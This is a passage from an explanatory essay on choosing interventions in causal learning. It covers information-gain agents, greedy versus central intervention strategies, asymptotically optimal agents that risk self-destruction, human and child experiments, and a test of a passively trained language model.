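because expected information gain is an average of such divergences over all hypotheses. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the agent's belief in it stays above zero with probability one. The agent's forecasts must therefore approach the true ones for every plan, with less weight on outcomes further in the future.

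The argument does not apply to a reward-seeking agent, because its best plan can keep a high value forever without teaching the agent anything. It also does not apply to an agent that maximizes only the next step's information gain, because that agent may ignore an informative place that takes several uninformative steps to reach. Orseau proves that his 2011 agent eventually behaves optimally, but only for certain ways of setting its planning horizon.

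The guarantee concerns what would happen from the agent's current position. After the agent dissolves the rock, it correctly predicts that no action will reveal anything. It never learns what the skipped scans would have shown, but this does not contradict the guarantee, because those scans are no longer possible.

### When the most informative intervention is a poor start

Greedy choices can waste interventions even when no action is destructive. In *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees*, Greenewald, Shanmugam and colleagues study causal graphs that form a tree, with every arrow pointing away from a single root variable. The agent has enough passive data to know which variables are linked but not which way any arrow points, so it only has to find the root. The barometer's fork and two chains are a small example, with the pressure, the needle or the storm as the possible root.

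If the agent sets a variable and makes enough runs, every neighbor that the variable causes will respond. If one neighbor does not respond, the root lies in that direction. If every neighbor responds, the variable is the root.

Suppose the tree has eight hubs, each linked to 1,000 outer variables, and six connecting variables that join the hubs. One of these six is at the center, and its three branches contain three, three and two hubs. Every variable in the tree is equally likely to be the root, but the figures here leave out the small chance that the root is a hub or a connecting variable.

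If the agent sets the central variable, it learns which branch contains the root, for an expected gain of 1.56 bits. If it sets a hub instead, it has a one-in-eight chance of finding the exact root among that hub's 1,000 outer variables. Otherwise, it learns only that the root is elsewhere. The expected gain is 1.79 bits, so the greedy agent sets a hub first.

The greedy agent then keeps trying hubs one at a time and needs 4.5 interventions on average and eight in the worst case. An agent that starts at the center can always finish in three, using the first two to find the right hub and the third to find the root among that hub's neighbors.

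With the planning recursion, the agent avoids the mistake as soon as it looks two steps ahead. Starting at the center then has a value of 6.24 bits, compared with 3.55 for starting at a hub. Narrowing down the hubs first makes the next intervention much more likely to find the root.

Greenewald and colleagues use a larger version with K hubs and about e^(4K) outer variables per hub. They prove that the greedy agent needs at least K/2 interventions on average, which is exponentially more than the best strategy's maximum of ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 (the brackets mean rounding up). With 1,000 hubs, the greedy agent needs at least 500 interventions on average, and the best strategy needs at most 11.

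But the bounds in this proof don't guarantee a gap until K = 11, where the tree has more than 10²⁰ variables. In these trees, the greedy agent's requirement grows only about as fast as log n, where n is the number of variables, while the best strategy's grows as log log n. The eight-hub example shows that the same weakness can appear in smaller trees, although the loss there is modest.

Their alternative is to set a central variable, meaning one where no branch has more than a one-half probability of containing the root. If all n variables are initially considered equally likely to be the root and each intervention is run enough times, this method takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ interventions, and on average at most twice as many as the best possible strategy. It also did better than the greedy rule in simulations on random trees with 30 variables and a single run per intervention. The greedy rule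 estimated information gain by sampling, so the comparison includes some estimation error.

This result concerns the order of interventions, not whether to intervene. The agent has already learned everything it can from passive data, so it intervenes at every step under both strategies.

### Agents that have to try everything

Requiring an agent to eventually perform well in any environment it might face creates another danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reward-seeking agents with such a guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a program can simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, with probability one. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this convergence only on average over time.

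Their main theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads toward maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability one, eventually either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it had no way to destroy itself.

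The proof first shows that, to keep its guarantee, the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up. If it tried one only a finite number of times, another computable environment would match everything the agent has seen but give maximal rewards forever after one more try. The agent would never collect those rewards, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

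If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches zero with more tries. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that keep arising with positive frequency.

An agent can satisfy the optimality guarantee and still fall into a trap, because it is judged only against the best policy available from its current state. Once the agent is trapped, no policy can do better, so the agent counts as optimal.

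The theorem does not apply directly to an agent that values only information, since such an agent has no guarantee about reward. It need not keep repeating an action once it expects to learn nothing more from it. But the theorem can still apply to a reward-seeking agent that uses information gain to explore. BayesExp and a related agent called Inq explore in bursts that maximize expected information gain, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

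AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but that step may never come. The agent initially gives "never" a probability of one half and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Trying again would then have a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action.

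An agent that sought only information would choose differently. The safe action always has the same result, so it yields 0 bits. If the agent took the safe action from step 101 to step 199, the risky action would have an expected gain of about 0.04 bits at step 200, and the agent would try it again.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer reward-seeking agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. Under their assumptions, Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. Since expected information gain determines only when Mentee explores, and the mentor chooses the actions, Mentee's safety while exploring depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous ones.

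## What happens when learners can choose between watching and intervening?

If the theory is right, learners should find out more about which way the causal arrows point by intervening than by watching, and more from well-chosen interventions than from random ones. Watching should prepare them better than intervening to predict a system that nobody disturbs. Few experiments test all these predictions together, and many don't give learners the option of watching.

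### Passive, random and active learners

Murphy tested all three predictions in simulations on three benchmark networks from earlier research, in which every variable had two possible values. He compared a learner that only observed, one that intervened at random, and an active learner that chose the intervention with the greatest expected information gain about the graph. The two that intervened could set at most two variables at once.

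Any pair of variables has an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. For each pair, Murphy subtracted the probability a learner gave the true answer from 1, then added up the results to get the learner's error. In the barometer example, suppose the fork is true and a learner with unlimited passive observations gives equal belief to the fork and the two chains. It would give each of the fork's two arrows a probability of 2/3, so each would add 1/3 to the error, for a total of 2/3.

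| Network | Variables | Possible graphs | Possible interventions | Graphs sampled | Trials | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 29,281 | 50 | 100 | 5 | Active |
| Asia | 8 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 128 | 100 | 10 | Active |
| Car troubleshooter | 12 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 288 | 300 | 5 | Active and random about equal |

On the two smaller networks, the active learner found the structure much faster than the random and passive learners. On the car network, it did no better than the random learner, but both had lower errors than the passive learner.

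Murphy presumed that the active learner had not sampled for long enough. It used only 300 sampled graphs to represent its beliefs about 5.2 × 10²⁶ possible graphs. His way of simulating outcomes may have contributed too. For each intervention, the learner drew 100 outcomes, all equally likely to be drawn. But the car network was close to deterministic, with about two-thirds of its probabilities expected to fall below 10% or above 90%. Setting two of its variables leaves 1,024 possible outcomes, most of them very unlikely, and 100 draws could easily miss the few that matter. With such poor estimates of information gain, the learner might choose interventions no better than at random. Even with perfect estimates, it would have looked only one step ahead, which Greenewald and colleagues showed can waste interventions.

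Murphy also tested how well the learners could predict new readings from the Asia network. When he set no variables, the passive learner predicted slightly better than the others at first, even though it had the wrong structure. When he set one or more, the learners that had intervened predicted better, and their advantage grew as he set more. He found the same pattern in the other networks, especially the more deterministic ones.

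Both parts of this result fit the theory. Over 80 runs, a learner that always sets two of eight variables gets 480 readings of variables left to vary naturally, while a passive learner gets 640. The passive learner therefore has more data on how the variables usually behave, and it needs the correct causal arrows only to predict what happens when someone intervenes.

Murphy chose his networks to allow comparison with the results in Tong and Koller's *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks* (2001). Their learner also chooses interventions to reduce uncertainty, but it adds up its uncertainty about each pair of variables separately. In the barometer example, the direction of each of the two arrows has an entropy of 0.918 bits, for a total of 1.84 bits. The entropy over the three graphs is only 1.585 bits, because the two directions are not independent. Watching has already ruled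 out the collider, so if the needle drives the pressure, the pressure must drive the storm. Murphy considers his measure, the entropy over whole graphs, better justified in theory.

But Tong and Koller's learner is faster because it samples possible causal orders of the variables instead of whole graphs, and twelve variables have only about 479 million orders. Murphy used whole graphs because he expected practical problems to require strong prior knowledge, which is easier to state about graphs than about orders.

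### Choosing interventions on 50 variables

*Interventions, Where and How?* extends the approach to 50 variables with nonlinear links. Its method chooses both the target and the value of each intervention. The learners started with some passive data and then intervened in batches. In 100 simulated runs, the method recovered the graph's causal predictions significantly faster than random intervention did.

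It also beat active intervention targeting (AIT), a rule by Scherrer and colleagues that picks targets for which candidate graphs make different predictions. But AIT performed as well once it could choose values and vary the interventions within a batch in the same way. The paper proves that AIT's score approximates information gain when the outcomes are normally distributed, so the two methods were mostly estimating the same quantity.

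How the learner chose the value made a clear difference. It did best when it searched for the most informative value, worse when it always set the variable to 0, and worst when it drew from values that had occurred naturally. The paper's explanation is that the candidate models already agree about common values, so there is little left to learn from those values. Herlau's example with four values per variable showed the same effect.

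Repeating the single best intervention for a whole batch did significantly worse than varying the interventions. As in the dose example, a repeat adds much less than the first run. A learner can build a varied batch one intervention at a time, checking what each would add to those already chosen. It can also draw interventions at random, favoring those with high individual scores. The two methods performed about equally well, but the random draw took 24 seconds and the one-at-a-time method took 285.

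The advantage over random choice was smaller on simulated gene networks from the DREAM benchmark, where the learner could only switch genes off and so had no values to choose. Random choice remained competitive, and the information-based method was significantly better only in some cases, including two networks based on *E. coli*. The comparison used six runs per network, so it could easily have missed small differences.

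None of these comparisons included a learner that only watched, so they support choosing interventions carefully but, unlike Murphy's experiments, do not measure the advantage of intervening over watching.

A learner can also choose what to observe without intervening. *Active Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks in an Observational Setting* (Ben-David and Sabato, 2022) shows that a learner able to record only some of the variables in each sample can need fewer samples, for some kinds of network, if it chooses which ones to record. For example, suppose a learner can record two of ten variables at a time and is unsure about only one pair. It would record that pair once in every 45 samples on average if it chose at random, but every time if it chose deliberately. An experiment that compares an active intervener with a passive watcher therefore mixes the advantage of choosing with that of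 intervening, and Murphy's random intervener separates the two.

### Do people choose informative interventions?

*Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003) examined how people learn from both kinds of data. Adults in such experiments do better when they can intervene. Later researchers often took this as evidence that people find it hard or impossible to learn causal structure by watching alone.

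How hard it is to learn causal direction by watching should depend on the hypothesis class. Suppose a parent and a child share a house, and one of them always passes colds to the other but never catches them back. If the parent infects the child, there will be days when only the child is ill but none when only the parent is. A single day with exactly one person ill therefore settles the direction. If this happens on 10% of days, and the observer starts with equal belief in the two directions, each day of watching has an expected gain of 0.1 bits. If infection were less certain, the observer might see both kinds of day under either hypothesis and learn much more slowly, or not at all.

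Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, studied how people choose interventions. Participants freely chose several interventions to try to identify probabilistic causal systems, and had an incentive to answer accurately. The researchers compared models that chose interventions to maximize expected information gain, the probability of a correct answer, or the expected score. The information gain model best described the successful participants.

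Participants had an incentive to be right, not to be informed, and the earlier two-variable example shows how these aims differ. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that X causes Y and considers one run of do(X=1). If Y=1, its belief rises to 94%. If Y=0, its belief falls to 64%, but "X causes Y" is still its best guess. Neither outcome would change its answer, so the run doesn't improve its chance of being right. The expected information gain is still 0.062 bits, and two results of Y=0 in a row would change the answer. A learner that considered only how the next run would affect its accuracy would therefore stop too early.

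The participants were far from ideal Bayesian learners, though. *Mechanisms of active causal learning* (2013), a conference poster by Bramley, describes most people as "forgetful conservative scholars" who choose tests that reduce their uncertainty but forget old evidence. They partly make up for the forgetting by holding on to their existing beliefs, which still reflect some of the forgotten evidence.

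The poster also reports that simple heuristics can produce the same patterns of choice. *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015) pursues this idea in two experiments with three and four variables. People were broadly successful, but their answers depended on their earlier ones, and they struggled when the systems were very noisy. A model that does not keep a probability for every possible graph captured their behavior. Choices that appear to maximize information gain may therefore come from a much simpler procedure.

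Children get better at choosing interventions with age. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2015) let children aged five to eight intervene freely on a system of three variables to find out whether it was a common cause or one of two chains. From the age of six or seven, children could use the results to identify a chain. Older children needed fewer interventions and chose more informative ones. Children who chose more informative interventions were also more likely to find the right structure.

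An example with three wheels, A, B and C, can show what makes an intervention informative in a task like this. A wheel always turns if its cause turns. The three hypotheses are equally likely, and A comes first in each.

| Wheel turned by hand | A drives both B and C | A drives B, B drives C | A drives C, C drives B | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C turn | B and C turn | B and C turn | 0 |
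| B | Nothing else turns | C turns | Nothing else turns | 0.918 |
| C | Nothing else turns | Nothing else turns | B turns | 0.918 |

Turning A has the largest effect but teaches the child nothing. Turning B and then C always identifies the structure, even in the common-cause case, where neither turn affects the other wheels.

### Information or control

A child who keeps turning A might simply enjoy making things happen. Researchers measure this kind of control as empowerment, the largest mutual information a learner can create between its actions and their outcomes. Expected information gain is also a mutual information, but between the outcome and the hypothesis.

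Suppose a toy has four unlabeled buttons, each of which always plays its own note, and the learner considers all 24 arrangements of the notes equally likely. The table shows how much the learner expects to learn from pressing an untried button, and how much control it has over the next note given what it knows.

| Buttons already tried | Information expected from an untried button (bits) | Control over the next note (bits) |
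|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.585 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.585 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

A learner that wants to increase its control has to find out what the buttons do, so at first it acts like one that wants information. The two behave differently only after the third button, when the information-seeking learner can work out the last note by elimination and has no reason to continue. The other learner now has full control and may go on playing.

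Infants behave in some ways like the second learner. In experiments that Carolyn Rovee-Collier described in 1979, a ribbon connected an infant's foot to a mobile, and infants as young as three months kicked to make it move. They kept kicking even after they had mostly stopped looking at the mobile, except for brief glances to check that it still worked. But infants in this kind of experiment also alternate between kicking and keeping still, as a learner would to test whether the kicks matter, so their behavior fits both motives.

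Older children and adults also seem to prefer different machines for different purposes. Both groups most often choose a machine with varied outputs that they can control when they need to make new things, but they shift toward one with random outputs when they want a machine to play with.

The shift toward randomness may not be a search for information. A learner who already knew a random machine's odds would learn nothing from it, like the Shannon agent at the noisy tile. But a child who still suspected a hidden pattern could reasonably expect to learn something. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what the child believes about the machine.

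### Learning from someone else's experiments

Watching a system is different from watching someone else intervene on it. Someone who reads a record of an intervention should update just as the experimenter does, as long as the record shows which variable the experimenter set and, when choosing it, the experimenter had no information about the system that the reader lacks. The reader's only disadvantage is not being able to choose the experiment.

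Very young children already treat events that a person causes differently from events that happen by themselves. Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik (2012) showed two-year-olds a toy car that turned on a light when it hit a certain block. If a person had pushed the car, the children later used that block to turn on the light. If the car had moved by itself, they looked toward the light in anticipation but did not use the block to turn it on. By about age four, children can usually draw such conclusions without seeing anyone act.

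*Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* includes a second experiment in which children did not choose or carry out the interventions themselves. They did no worse than the children who had intervened, as the theory predicts for learners with equally good data. But the informativeness of the interventions no longer predicted how well the children did. The researchers suggest that children learn differently when they are not the ones intervening. Choosing an intervention may help a child pay attention to the question it answers, a benefit that expected information gain does not measure.

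In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an artificial agent could learn how to experiment from records alone. Each simulated episode had a new causal graph with five variables. An expert spent the first five steps setting each variable once, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned to imitate the expert from records of these episodes and did not act during training.

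In the training graphs, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent experiment in graphs where D was the main influence on E. The agent discovered this link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

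The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert set only those. The agent learned to do the same, even for combinations of five it had never seen in training. But it needed varied training data to generalize, doing well with 1,277 graph structures, less well with 428, and poorly with 195.

In the comparison closest to the choice between watching and intervening, the agent made five passive observations instead of taking five experimental steps, in both training and testing. It earned much less reward, though more than an agent that skipped the first stage.

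This gap may be due to the size of the interventions rather than Markov equivalence. The experiments set variables to 4 or −4, while the noise had an average variance of about 0.5. Consider a single link whose direction the agent knows but whose strength lies between −2 and 2. If we treat the strength as normally distributed with the same variance and ignore the nonlinear part of the system, the earlier dose formula gives about 2.7 bits for one intervention. Five passive observations of a cause with a natural variance of 0.5 give at most about 1.5 bits. The agent would therefore have learned less by watching in the time available, even if watching could eventually have revealed the whole graph. The test supports the argument about large interventions at least as much as the one about causal direction.

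The agent copied an expert that always experimented, so it did not choose experiments by their expected information gain or decide for itself that experimenting was better than watching. Even this kind of imitation does not always work. Lampinen and colleagues cite a test by Kosoy and colleagues in which an imitating agent performed poorly. Another agent trained on records did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

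### An early test with a language model

Lampinen and colleagues also studied a game in which objects differ in color, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features is correct, and the agent earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in that feature. The agent first gets three trials to change one feature of an object and see whether choosing a unique object earns a reward. It then has to choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature.

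They turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the correct feature was always one of two, such as color or shape. The model then played a game in which the correct feature was the third. It could succeed only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success when one of the two familiar features was correct but did not generalize to the new one.

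The model could not choose to watch, because every experimental trial required it to change something. The procedure also used more tests than necessary. If all three features are equally likely to be correct, testing color has an expected gain of 0.918 bits, and testing shape next adds 0.667 bits on average. The total of 1.585 bits is all the information needed to identify the correct feature, so testing texture adds nothing. However, the expert in the examples always tested all three features in the same order, and Lampinen and colleagues found that this fixed order was important for the model's success. The result shows that the model could carry out a procedure and apply what it found to a new case, but not that it looked for the most informative experiment.

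The explanations provided information that the rewards alone could not. In another version of the game, agents trained on records in which the rewarded object was always unique in all three features: color, shape and texture. If each feature is equally likely to be the correct one, these rewards provide 0 bits about which feature matters, while a truthful statement that shape matters provides all 1.585 bits. Agents that learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape when the unique color, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. The same method worked for color and texture. Written records can therefore teach a passive reader about causes both by describing interventions and by stating what others concluded from them.

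Chinchilla is now several generations old, so its performance does not indicate what current language models can do. It is still useful as evidence about passive training because it was not trained further by acting and receiving feedback. Many later models were, and Lampinen and colleagues expect such training to produce causal strategies that are more reliable and generalize better. If one of those models experiments well, we cannot tell from its success alone whether it learned to do so from reading or from acting.
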